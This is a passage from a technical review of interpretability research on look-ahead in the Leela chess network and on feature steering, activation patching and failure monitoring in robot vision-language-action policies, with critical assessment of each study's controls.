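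Each player's turn counts as one move here. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations on h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

To find positions where looking ahead would help, the researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. They kept about 22,500 in which Leela gave every correct move a probability of at least 50% and a much smaller network gave none of them more than 10%. For each puzzle, they created a second position by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They chose a change that made the original solution bad by Leela's evaluation but had little effect on the small network's output. They then patched activations from the changed position into Leela's run on the original, one square and one layer at a time.

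They measured the drop in the log odds of the correct move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If the move starts at 50% probability, a drop of 1.88 lowers it to 13%, and a drop of 1.5 lowers it to 18%.

| Test | Result | Control |
|---|---|---|
| patch the third move's target square in layer 10 | average drop of 1.88 | 0.55 for the most important other square |
| remove one attention link, from the third move's target square to the first's | drop above 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles | much smaller effect from removing the head's other 4,095 links |
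| remove the links by which the third move's piece could affect other squares | drop of at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles | little effect for other piece types or a random square |
| probe for the third move's target square | 92% correct | 15% in a network with random weights |

The first control is strict because, for each puzzle, the researchers took the largest effect among the 61 squares other than the two target squares and the square they had changed.

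The second test concerns attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between squares. One head in layer 12, L12H12, often carries information from the third move's target square back to the first move's target square (from h4 to g6 in the example). The third test uses heads that link squares according to how a particular piece moves. Among the network's 360 heads, Jenner and colleagues found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In the example, they would block the rook heads from carrying information out of h4, except to the square the rook came from. The network could then still register the rook's move to h4, but these heads could no longer carry information about its consequences. They ran this test only on puzzles that continue beyond the third move.

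The probe has the same form as an attention head. It starts from the activations on the first move's target square $t_1$ and scores every square $y$ as a candidate for the third move's target:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\big(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1}\big)$$

The matrices $U$ and $V$ are learned. Accuracy peaked after layer 12. Such a high score is possible because each puzzle has a single best line and the opponent's reply is easy to predict.

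In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. In the other puzzles, the effects were weaker and the single link in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other links combined. The puzzles were selected for difficulty, so the results provide little evidence about ordinary positions.

These patching experiments test only whether the correct move loses probability. Damaging the network's computation could also cause that, so the evidence that the network uses future moves depends on the controls. A more demanding test would patch in a different future move and check whether the network switches to the first move that prepares it.

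### Longer lines and competing lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's target square had some effect in most kinds of puzzle with five or more moves. The effect was strong when the third and fourth moves landed on the same square, and almost absent when the fourth and fifth moves did. Probes for the seventh move's square had low accuracy, but did better than probes on a random network. Head L12H12 mattered most in lines that end in checkmate, while head L12H17 was more active in other lines. The network therefore seems to have several mechanisms for particular kinds of line. Cruz concludes that the results can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

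Jenner and colleagues had followed only one line of play per position. Cruz also examined 609 positions with two good lines, where the network gave each first move a probability of about 50%. Patching the square of the third move in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers several lines. It does not show that the network compares them before its output, because the probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering one move's probability raises the other's. L12H12 appeared to carry information within each line separately, which is also consistent with the network evaluating the two lines independently.

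Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, provide similar evidence from BT4, a newer Leela network. They ranked internal features by how much removing each one changed a move's probability, then compared the top 100 features for each of the two most likely moves. On average, the two lists shared about 13 features, or 7.05% of all the features on either list, compared with 0.17% for random features. The overlap was 1.63% when the network strongly favoured one move and 8.39% when it was undecided.

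### Solutions that the last layer discards

Looking ahead may affect the network's output without deciding the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela would choose at each layer by setting the contributions of all later layers to zero and passing the result to the part of the network that scores moves. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. They found 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" after applying filters like those of Jenner and colleagues.

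An early layer could pick the right move by chance or through a bias towards captures and checks, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's target square again had an unusually large effect. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 61.6% of the forgotten puzzles, removing the single link in L12H12 had a larger effect than removing the head's other links. The correct move still ranked first after the last attention step in 63.4% of cases, so much of the reversal happens in the final layer's feed-forward block.

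The correct move began a line with a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network chose a quiet move instead in 68.3%. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safety. For a concept $c$, such as the strength of the opponent's threats, they calculated how much the network's choice would change it on average,

$$\Delta c = \sum_m p(m)\,\big[c(s_m) - c(s)\big],$$

where $s$ is the current position and $s_m$ the position after move $m$. The average gradient of $\Delta c$ with respect to a layer's activations gives a steering direction. Steering layer 13 to put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats raised the share of solved puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4% in a general set of 10,000. The best strength solved 519 more puzzles and lost 129. On the separate set of 8,648 forgotten puzzles, it recovered 71.7%. Random directions, with their strength tuned in the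 same way, did much worse.

Steering clearly makes the network play more boldly, but the results are weaker evidence that a preference for safety had suppressed the solutions. With the same edit, the network solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in the general set and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. Puzzle solutions are often sacrifices, so a bolder network would solve more puzzles even if it had never found the answers internally. Forgotten puzzles may also be easier to recover because the network was already close to choosing the correct move. Steering along the gradients of other chess concepts beat steering along random directions too, though the effects were smaller and less consistent.

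The errors do not come from a misleading training target. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received an average of 93.1% of the visits. The full program also finds these moves with enough search, so researchers who tested only the full program could have missed the problem. Studying the look-ahead mechanism alone would have led them to predict the wrong move.

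### Editing the board inside the network

Lin and colleagues traced single decisions in more detail. They replaced BT4's feed-forward blocks with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a block's output from its input, and decomposed its attention heads into sparse features in a similar way. They checked the meaning of some features against explicit chess rules. One feature is active on squares that an enemy rook defends along its row. Of the squares where it was active, 99.3% satisfied this rule, but it was active on only 23.8% of the squares that satisfied the rule.

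The main example is a position where White can checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gives this move 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%.

| Edit | Probability of the checkmate |
|---|---|
| none | 28.8% |
| stop three features from carrying the white bishop's influence to h7 | 23.4% |
| subtract twice the normal value of those features | 0.7% |
| copy the rook-defence feature to h7 | 9.3% |
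| take White's pawn on g2 off the board | 91.7% |
| remove the feature that detects that pawn | 90.6% |

Copying the rook feature is the most specific edit. It makes the checkmate less attractive, as expected, because a rook defending h7 could capture the queen. The drop to 0.7% is less informative, because subtracting a feature's value twice reverses the feature instead of removing it.

Lin and colleagues argue that the network gives the checkmate too low a probability because it overestimates how much the pawn on g2 matters for defence. The last two rows agree closely, but removing the pawn detector in the first layer is almost the same as removing the pawn from the input. The intermediate steps have much smaller effects. Steering a feature for queen exchanges, one of these steps, raised the checkmate's probability by 3.62%, so most of the jump to about 91% remains unexplained. These edits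 also come from a single position, and the main account does not compare them with equal edits to random features.

Copying the rook feature changes how the network represents the current board. Researchers made similar edits in Othello-GPT and Chess-GPT, networks trained only to predict the next move from the moves so far. Unlike Leela, these networks do not receive the board as input, but Jenner and colleagues note that they can learn to track it. When researchers decode the board from the activations and edit it, for instance by changing the owner of a disc, the predicted moves change to fit the edited board. Random damage would rarely produce moves that are legal on that particular board, so this is stronger evidence that a network uses the decoded information than any of the AlphaZero probes provide. But whether a move is legal depends on the current position, so these edits do not test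 whether the networks consider later positions.

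## Robot policies built on language models: steering single features

Unlike a chess network, which learns only from chess, a vision-language-action model (VLA) begins as a network trained on text and pictures from the internet. Further training on recorded robot movements turns that network into a policy. The original network already represented the meanings of words such as "slow" and "up", so researchers can search a VLA for factors that correspond to particular words.

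### From an instruction to a movement

A VLA receives camera images, an instruction such as "put the bowl on the stove" and usually the robot's joint positions. It cuts each image into patches and turns each patch into a token, as it does with words. The pretrained transformer, called the backbone, processes all the tokens together and keeps a residual stream for each.

VLAs produce movements in two main ways. Some output actions as tokens, as a language model outputs text, and others generate actions with a second network. OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters, uses tokens. Each action consists of seven numbers for the hand's movement, its rotation and the gripper, and the model picks one of 256 values for each number by outputting a token reserved for that purpose. π0-FAST also outputs action tokens, but for a short sequence of actions, called a chunk. π0.5 has a second network, the action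 expert, which starts from random numbers and refines them into a chunk in several steps, much as a diffusion model makes a picture. An edit to the backbone can change the movement only through the intermediate results that the action expert reads from it.

### Naming units by the words they favour

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, searched for factors in the backbone's feed-forward blocks. Such a block adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the residual stream:

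$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$, and $w_i$ is the vector it contributes. In its last step, the model multiplies its final activations by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying $w_i$ by the same matrix shows which tokens score highest for that unit. For example, the top five tokens of one OpenVLA unit were all spellings of "up".

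In a random sample, units in π0 favoured recognisable groups of words about as often as units in the vision-language model it came from. So robot training preserved much of this structure, although it rewarded only action tokens. But units are named for their effect on words, which the policy no longer outputs. In the last layer, a unit's weight on "slow" cannot affect the movement, because only its weights on action tokens matter there. In earlier layers, a "slow" unit affects speed only if later layers turn the word's meaning into slower actions.

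To test this, Häon and colleagues chose a set $S$ of units with related words and fixed their activations at a value $\alpha$, which shifts the residual stream by

$$\Delta x = \sum_{i \in S} (\alpha - f_i(x))\, w_i.$$

Häon and colleagues ran OpenVLA on ten long tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household tasks for a robot arm. On average, the hand moved 27.73% further with "fast" units fixed than with "slow" ones. We can't tell from this comparison which of the two edits changed the usual movement, and the simulation had no control with random units. The researchers also report no success rates, and they note that a "slow" set may make the robot careful or just get it stuck. In a second test, "up" units from the later half of the layers moved the hand an average of 0.086 along the measured axis, while units from the earlier half moved it only 0.007.

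The physical tests used π0-FAST on a UR5 robot arm and had better controls. Häon and colleagues first trained the policy on recordings of the arm carrying a toy at three heights or three speeds, with instructions that never mentioned height or speed. They then held the activations of six units constant at a time. Half of the units in the "slow" set favoured the word "safe".

In ten rollouts per condition, the arm carried the toy lowest when the researchers fixed the "low" units. Fixing the "high" units or a control set of six random units had little effect. In the speed test, the "slow" units produced the smallest movements, while the "fast" units produced movements similar to those with no edit. The speed test covered only single actions, because the arm always carried out the unedited action while the researchers recorded what the edited policy would have done.

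Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already treat its usual movement as high and fast. Adding the maze agent's cheese vector failed in a similar way when the maze already contained cheese. Adding words to the instruction worked less well than fixing units, but it produced odd instructions ("low place penguin in basket") unlike any in the robot's training.

Jin and colleagues tried the method on a different factor and model in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*. They used units for "red" and "yellow" to steer π0.5, running on a physical arm, towards chips of one colour. Over ten rollouts per condition, the results overlapped with those from random vectors, while naming the colour in the instruction worked clearly better. The units were in the backbone, so their effect had to pass through the action expert, which may partly explain why the results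 differed from those with π0-FAST.

### Features that change at events

Jin and colleagues' main method selects SAE features by what the robot is doing when they change. For each rollout, it finds the smallest set of moments at which the hand's positions, joined by straight lines, approximate its full path. It then groups moments from the same task that are similar in camera image, arm position, gripper state and progress. A group counts as an event, such as grasping or releasing a bowl, if it recurs in at least half of the task's rollouts.

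The method then compares each feature's activation around an event with three shapes: a brief pulse, a rise and a fall. It first subtracts each shape's average from that shape, so a feature that stays constantly high scores zero. For example, over a window of three steps, the rise $(-1, 1, 1)$ becomes $(-0.82, 0.41, 0.41)$ after centring and scaling to length 1. A feature with activations 0, 3 and 3 then scores 2.45, and one with 3, 3 and 3 scores 0.

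To test a feature, Jin and colleagues multiply its activation $z_i$ by $\alpha$ and add only the resulting difference to the layer:

$$h' = h + (\alpha - 1)\, z_i\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's direction. This leaves alone whatever the SAE fails to capture, which turns out to matter a great deal. When they replaced OpenVLA's last-layer activations with the SAE's reconstruction, success fell from 68.0% to 34.8%, even though the reconstruction explained 99.5% of the variance.

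The table shows success rates in simulated LIBERO rollouts with one feature set to zero throughout, averaged over the top few features of each kind.

| Where | No edit | Features that change at events | Features most active overall | Random active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 73.0% |
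| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

In OpenVLA, features selected by their timing mattered more than the most active features. In the action expert, removing almost any highly active feature stopped the robot from doing its task, so the result there is weak evidence about events.

Part of the effect comes from the size of the edit, because zeroing a strongly active feature changes the layer more than zeroing a weak one. Jin and colleagues therefore reduced a selected feature by 40% in layer 17 of the action expert and made edits of equal size along other directions. Success fell from 99.0% to 77.0% with the SAE feature, to 79.5% with a direction from PCA and to 89.0% with a direction from a random set. In OpenVLA, none of these milder edits had a measurable effect, so this comparison doesn't show whether the drop to 48.8% depends on which directions were edited.

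The features also affected more than one task. Removing an OpenVLA feature lowered success by 17.8 percentage points on the task whose event was used to select it, and by 17.3 points on a different task. Jin and colleagues conclude that many of these features are involved in movements that tasks share, such as reaching and grasping.

Success depended heavily on how long the edit lasted. On starting states where the unedited π0.5 succeeded, zeroing a feature throughout reduced the success rate to 16.7%, while zeroing it for only the last 30 steps before the expected finish reduced it to 71.1%.

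Amplifying a feature gives better evidence of control, since damage rarely makes a robot lift a bowl higher and still put it in the right place. With one feature multiplied by 1.5, π0.5 lifted a bowl 7.2 cm higher on average and completed all 20 trials. However, amplifying a feature from the random comparison group also added 6.1 cm, and the robot succeeded in all 30 trials. A follow-up with other features on new starting states found smaller effects. With one feature amplified, the robot lifted a bowl 0.9 cm higher, and with another, it lifted a milk carton no higher than it did with a random feature amplified. Amplifying the bowl feature under an unrelated instruction did not increase lift. This fits how the edit works, since it multiplies $z_i$ and so does nothing while the feature is inactive.

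On the physical arm, suppressing selected features in layer 17 of the action expert left the hand further from the chips named in the instruction, but did not reliably control which colour the arm approached.

### When one direction is not enough

Some factors cannot be represented as more or less of something along a single direction. Suppose a network represents the angle $\theta$ of a gripper as $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. Adding $(-1, 0)$ turns 60° into 120°, but at 0° it gives $(0, 0)$, which represents no angle. An SAE would typically cover this circle with several features, each active on one arc, and a researcher would have to work out that they all represent the gripper's angle.

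*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) instead uses block-sparse featurizers, which give each feature several coordinates. The reconstruction is

$$\hat h = \sum_g D_g z_g, \qquad z_g \in \mathbb{R}^3,$$

and only the blocks with the largest $\lVert z_g \rVert$ stay active. The length of $z_g$ shows how strongly the feature is present, and its position within the block shows which value it has. In π0.5, one block varied with the hand's position in space over an episode, although the policy receives only joint angles.

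The researchers tested steering on MolmoAct2, another VLA, with two objects at opposite ends of a table. They told the policy to pick up one object and edited features to redirect its first chunk of actions towards the other. As a reference, they patched in whole activations from a run aimed at the other object. If the patch moves the chunk's endpoint by $\Delta_{\text{patch}}$ and the feature edit moves it by $\Delta_{\text{edit}}$, the score is

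$$R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{edit}} \cdot \Delta_{\text{patch}}}{\lVert \Delta_{\text{patch}} \rVert^2}.$$

The measure counts only movement along the direction in which the patch moves the endpoint. If the patch moves it 10 cm left, an edit that moves it 8 cm left and 5 cm up scores 80%. The features were selected by a search on some scenes or instructions, and the table shows average results on others.

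| What the edit changes | Blocks edited | Score with blocks | SAE features edited | Score with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| which object the instruction names (layer 3) | 2.15 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| where the objects appear in the image (layer 7) | 20.40 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| where the hand should go (layer 23) | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

The paper describes the blocks as more compact, but each block contains three numbers, so the edit to the named object changes about 6.5 numbers with blocks and 3.5 with the SAE. The image edit changes about 61 numbers with blocks and 36 with the SAE. Blocks need fewer named parts, which helps people interpret them, but these single-action tests do not show that blocks describe the factor more compactly. A variant that penalises reconstruction errors according to how much they change the action improved the score only for the image edit.

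Whole rollouts give stronger evidence for blocks. The robot had to put one object in a basket, while an edit to the object's noun, applied throughout the rollout, was meant to redirect it to another object. Over 60 trials, editing with blocks led the robot to choose the other object every time and complete the task with it in 93.3% of trials. With SAE features, it chose the other object in 88.3% of trials and completed the task with it in 75.0%. It is unclear from the description whether these trials used a physical robot, and there is no comparison with random features. The edit has much the same effect as typing the other noun, so its value is as evidence that the choice of object passes through these features.

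### Movements that go the wrong way

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) tested SAE features for the direction of the arm's next movement. They named a feature after a fact only if that fact was true in at least 90% of the cases where the feature was active, and they checked this again on new rollouts.

In simulated OpenVLA rollouts, researchers fixed a feature at 1.5 times the highest value it had reached during SAE training. For 12 of 14 movements, such as moving the arm left or up on a particular set of tasks, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. Within 20 steps, the arm was 5 to 22 cm from its usual position. Steering with other active features or random directions raised the share by no more than 8 percentage points. The test measured movement, not task completion,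 which a constant push in one direction would probably prevent.

On π0.5, the same edit moved the arm along the right axis but in the wrong direction. Holding the feature for movement along $+x$ at a fixed value lowered the share of steps that moved that way from 36% to 6%, compared with 48% for random features. Directions found by supervised probes also pointed against the gradient of the action, so a wrong label does not explain the reversal. The reversal may occur because the action expert receives its own unfinished chunk at every refinement step. If the feature represents that input, raising it would make the chunk appear to move too far along $+x$ already, and the next refinement would correct it in the opposite direction. The speed reading in a driving policy could cause a reversal in the same way.

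Other researchers have found fewer features with stable meanings. According to Ahmed and colleagues, Swann and colleagues steered π0.5 and OpenVLA with SAE features, but classed at most one feature in ten as general, and in OpenVLA fewer than one in 200. The rest responded to particular episodes or scenes, which Ahmed and colleagues attribute partly to averaging a frame's tokens before training the SAE. Jin and colleagues report that Khan and colleagues derive SAE steering directions from pairs of inputs that require different actions, and that Buurmeijer and colleagues use linear probes to read and steer features.

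### World action models

World action models predict both how the scene will change and what the robot should do, and many are built on video generators. In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) tried to make three world action models less sensitive to a moved camera, a different starting position for the gripper and noisy images.

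Hong and colleagues recorded activations with and without each disturbance and took the differences. Before checking whether the two groups separated, they reduced the activations to three dimensions, because a linear classifier can separate any two groups when there are few samples and thousands of dimensions. The disturbed and undisturbed activations separated clearly in Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT, but hardly at all in LingBot-VA. They therefore predicted that the first two models would respond well to steering and the third would not, and they report that the interventions confirmed this. Three models are limited evidence that separability predicts steerability.

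A simple edit adds the same vector at every step, even when the activation is already on target. WA-LQR, a method from Hong and colleagues, measures how far the activation is from a target along the chosen direction and computes a correction that balances the remaining error against the size of the edit. For example, if the target is 2, an activation already at 2 needs no change, but a fixed addition of 1 would move it to 3. The feedback runs from layer to layer inside the network, so it can correct an activation but does not check whether the robot's hand ended up in the right place. Hong and colleagues report that WA-LQR made Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT more robust on simulated LIBERO tasks than no steering or a changed instruction did.

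### Which factors steer well

The tests differ so much in how they measure success that a strong result in one may say little about another.

| Factor | Test | Effect | Did the robot still do its task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| speed, π0-FAST | single actions, physical arm | slower, but not faster | edited actions not carried out |
| carrying height, π0-FAST | whole rollouts, physical arm | lower, but not higher | no success rates |
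| direction of movement, OpenVLA | whole rollouts, simulation | strong for 12 of 14 movements | not measured |
| height of a lift, π0.5 | whole rollouts, simulation | 0.9 to 7.2 cm higher for some features | yes, almost always |
| colour of the target, π0.5 | whole rollouts, physical arm | no reliable control | only approach measured |
| choice of object, MolmoAct2 | whole rollouts | redirected in every trial with blocks | yes, in 93.3% of trials |
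| position of the target, MolmoAct2 | single actions | nearly as strong as a full patch | not tested |

The choice of object probably steers well because it stays the same for the whole task. The rest of the policy can still look for the new object, reach for it and correct its own errors. An edit to a target position may work just as well on the first chunk, but the right movement changes as soon as the arm moves. Edits to image tokens have the same problem, because the tokens that show an object change when the object or the wrist camera moves. The researchers behind the block features name both changes as obstacles to using these edits over a whole rollout.

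Speed and height are easier to adjust when the policy has already learned a range of them. The UR5's training included three heights and three speeds, so the edits may have selected among learned movements. Producing a new movement is harder because several actions have to fit together as the scene changes. An edit can also influence the action without giving useful control. The π0.5 action expert was the most sensitive place to edit, but most large edits there only made the robot fail.

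### Predicting a failure and preventing one

Ahmed and colleagues' main purpose was to detect failures. For each named feature, their monitor records whether it is active, how often it has been active recently and how often it switches on and off. These numbers form a vector $u_t$, and a linear model computes a failure score, $s_t = w^\top u_t + w_0$. Because the score is a sum, the difference from an average successful step splits exactly into contributions:

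$$s_t - \bar s = \sum_j w_j\,(u_{t,j} - \bar u_j)$$

If the feature for closing the gripper became active while the feature for being near the bowl stayed off, the monitor would report that the policy had selected the closing action too early.

In simulation, the score separated failed from successful π0.5 rollouts with an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for a monitor that used all activations. It raised false alarms in 3% of successful rollouts, compared with 6% for that monitor, and its median alarm came 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 25. On a physical arm, the main version scored 0.70 on one task and 0.60 on another, with uncertainty intervals that included chance. An operator ended failing attempts after about two seconds, which left little for the monitor to detect.

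The explanations were less accurate than the alarms. A language model turned the contributions into a short note on each failure, and these notes gave the right type of failure for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures and 3 of 8 failures on the physical arm. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to gaps in the list of concepts.

A feature can predict a failure without helping to cause it. For example, if the feature that represents a grasped bowl stays off, the robot will probably fail, because it has not grasped the bowl. Switching the feature on would not put the bowl in the gripper, and might make the robot move to the plate without it. Jin and colleagues' experiments show that removing a feature can cause a failure, but not that ordinary failures happen because that feature is missing.

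Ahmed and colleagues steer features only to check what they mean, and do not offer a way to recover from failure. To show that correcting a feature prevents failures, researchers would have to start from states where the policy usually fails, correct the feature when the alarm goes off, and count the successes. As a control, they would have to make equally large edits to other features.

A predictive feature can still help change behaviour through the training data, because it only needs to identify the relevant recordings. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* describes a π0.5 block that was active in 56 of 81 moments of recovery from a failed grasp and in none of 25 successful grasps. The researchers used it to find similar moments in a large robot dataset, then retrained the policy so that it did not learn from the actions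 in those moments, which made up 1.38% of all actions.

When someone closed the gripper before a grasp, the retrained policy averaged 12.93 seconds to reopen it, versus 3.13 for the ordinary policy and 4.34 for one retrained with random moments removed. (The main text reports an increase from 1.89 to 14.25 seconds, over fewer trials.) In ordinary trials, the retrained policy completed the task every time. The experiment shows that the block identified data that help a policy learn to recover. But the block was never edited in a running policy, so it may be correlated with recovery without causing it.

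## Robot policies built on language models: replacing a whole internal state

If steering a single feature moves a robot's hand towards a bowl, the feature may represent either the bowl or the place where the bowl usually is. These are hard to tell apart in LIBERO, the simulated benchmark used for many of the VLA results, because objects nearly always start close to where they were in the training demonstrations. A policy can therefore succeed by finding the named object or by repeating a movement to a familiar spot.

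Moving the objects separates the two. In the benchmark *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), policies that complete over 90% of ordinary LIBERO tasks mostly fail when objects change position. On one group of tasks, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time, while OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varies seven aspects of a task, including object layout, lighting and camera angle, and some modest changes lowered success from 95% to below 30%. The scores don't show why a policy fails. It may move to the object's old location, fail to recognise the object, or reach it but fail to grasp it.

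Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, looked for the cause inside the network. They ran over 420,000 rollouts on five VLAs and on ACT, a small policy that takes no instruction. Their main experiment copies a whole internal state, recorded during one task, into the policy during another. The robot's hand should go to the soup in the new scene if the state stands for "pick up the soup", but to where the soup was during the recording if it stands for "move to this place".

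### Writing one task into another

The edit patches whole layers at every step. The researchers record the activations during a successful rollout of task A, then write them into the policy as it runs on task B, with B's images and instruction. In π0.5, the main experiments overwrite layers 16 and 17 of the action expert at all 50 action tokens, the positions where the expert computes the 50 actions of a chunk.

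To score the result, they compare each edited action $a_t$ with the actions from unedited runs of both tasks:

$$\Delta_t = \cos(a_t, a^A_t) - \cos(a_t, a^B_t)$$

The cosine is 1 for two actions in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The override rate is the share of cases that favour A, leaving out near-ties:

$$\text{override rate} = \Pr[\Delta_t > 0.05 \;\mid\; |\Delta_t| > 0.05]$$

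Suppose the edited action and A's action are both $(1, 0)$. If B's action is $(0.6, 0.8)$, then $\Delta_t = 0.4$ and the case counts for A. If B's action is $(0.98, 0.2)$, then $\Delta_t$ is about 0.02 and the case is excluded.

Leaving out ties makes sense when both tasks call for the same movement, but the rate then describes only the remaining steps. Ties make up 0.3% of steps in π0.5 and 60% in X-VLA, so Grant and colleagues also report $\Pr[\Delta_t > 0]$ over all steps. X-VLA's rate falls from 99.8% to 39.5%. Steps outside the tie band would account for about 40% on their own, so hardly any ties can have $\Delta_t > 0$. Small random differences would fall on both sides of zero, which suggests that many of these ties are exact.

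| Policy | Episodes | Override, ties excluded | Override, ties included | Task B completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 39.5% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7% (hand velocity) | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

GR00T's two figures differ mainly because the first compares commanded actions and the second compares the hand's velocity. Only 5.6% of the velocity comparisons were ties. Judged by velocity, the hand moved more as it does in an unedited run of task B, but it never completed the task.

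SmolVLA's 52.1% is the average of two different results. Overwriting its action expert produced task A's behaviour in 78.6% of episodes, and overwriting its vision-language part did so in 25.6%. Edits to the action expert tended to send the arm to the wrong place, while edits to the vision-language part tended to leave the arm stalled. The edit had no effect in ACT, so the experiment gives no evidence about policies without language.

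As a control, Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's recorded activations with random vectors of the same length. Over 200 episodes, 45.5% of the results were closer to A than to B, about what chance would give, so a large disturbance alone does not produce task A's movements. They also compared the shapes of whole paths in 338 π0.5 episodes, allowing for differences in timing. The edited path was closer to A's in 87.0% of them, but in only 45.8% of the 24 episodes with long tasks.

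Grant and colleagues conclude that the activations hold a "coordinate-bound motor program", a movement tied to fixed places in the workspace.

### The replay on a physical arm

They repeated the experiment on a UR10e robot arm, with a π0.5 policy trained on seven tabletop tasks. The policy completed 160 of 210 ordinary attempts. The experiment's two tasks were to put a soft toy in a bowl and to stack a grey block on a blue one.

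| Edit | Block task performed when told to move the toy | Toy task performed when told to stack the blocks |
|---|---|---|
| recorded activations | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| none | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| random direction, same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the eight failures with recorded activations, the arm reached for the toy but did not manage to grasp it.

The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded position, closed its gripper there and later opened it. If another block was there, the arm picked up that block instead. Otherwise, the gripper closed on nothing.

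### Why the edited arm misses the object

The location of the edit explains this outcome. π0.5's action expert has 18 layers, numbered from 0, so layers 16 and 17 are the last two, and only a fixed readout follows them. Once the researchers overwrite layer 17, the expert's output no longer depends on the camera images.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the random noise from which the expert starts a chunk, and $\delta v_k$ the change it makes at refinement step $k$. In the recording, the finished chunk is

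$$a^A = \varepsilon_A + \delta \sum_k v^A_k.$$

During the replay, the overwritten layers produce the same $v^A_k$, but the noise may differ:

$$a = \varepsilon_B + \delta \sum_k v^A_k = a^A + \varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A$$

On the physical arm, Grant and colleagues reused the original noise, so $a = a^A$. They checked in simulation that this reproduces the recorded action exactly. The arm was therefore playing back recorded commands, and it would have missed a moved object even if the policy had originally used vision to locate that object. When they gave the unedited policy the recorded task's instruction, it reached the displaced object. The 50 trials therefore show that the replay does not depend on the scene, but they are not evidence that the policy's own actions are independent of it.

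The same argument weakens the 99.6% result. The simulations drew new noise, so π0.5's commands were task A's commands plus a random offset, and a high override rate mostly confirms that the last layers determine the output. The edit would force A's commands on a policy however it had been trained, which explains why the rate stayed at 54 of 54 when the researchers trained π0.5 on a tenth of the demonstrations. The unchanged rate is therefore weak evidence for their conclusion that location binding doesn't come from having too little data.

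A high rate also does not require the recorded steps to be in their original order. When Grant and colleagues shuffled the steps, 87.0% of episodes still counted as task A, compared with 100% without shuffling. In three other trained versions of the policy, the shuffled rate was 70% to 83%.

Partial edits are somewhat more informative because the policy can still respond to the scene. With a mixture of 25% recorded and 75% live activations, 4 of 35 episodes counted as task A. With equal parts, 34 did. Success on task B fell from 97.1% without an edit to 54.3% with the first mixture and 8.6% with the second. So a larger share of recorded activations pushes the arm more strongly towards task A, and at equal parts the policy's own corrections are usually not enough to complete task B. These episodes cover only seven pairs of tasks.

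Edits to early layers would also avoid the problem, since later layers could still use information about the scene. The OpenVLA-OFT episodes include edits to the first layer and edits to the last, but the reported rates combine the two.

### Edits that leave the policy free to look

A less prominent experiment in the same study changes the goal without prescribing the movement. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with filler words and added one direction to layer 2 of π0.5's backbone, only at the instruction's positions. The direction was the average difference between activations with the true instruction and with the filler.

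| Input to π0.5 | Chosen task completed |
|---|---|
| true instruction | 139 of 150 |
| filler | 12 of 150 |
| filler, plus the task's direction | 113 of 150 |
| filler, plus a random direction | 6 of 150 |
| filler, plus another task's direction | 2 of 150 |

Everything after layer 2 still ran normally on the current images, so the arm was not replaying commands. The direction selects a task, but because the objects were in the same places as in training, the experiment does not show whether the direction selects an object or a place. Repeating the experiment with the objects moved would show which.

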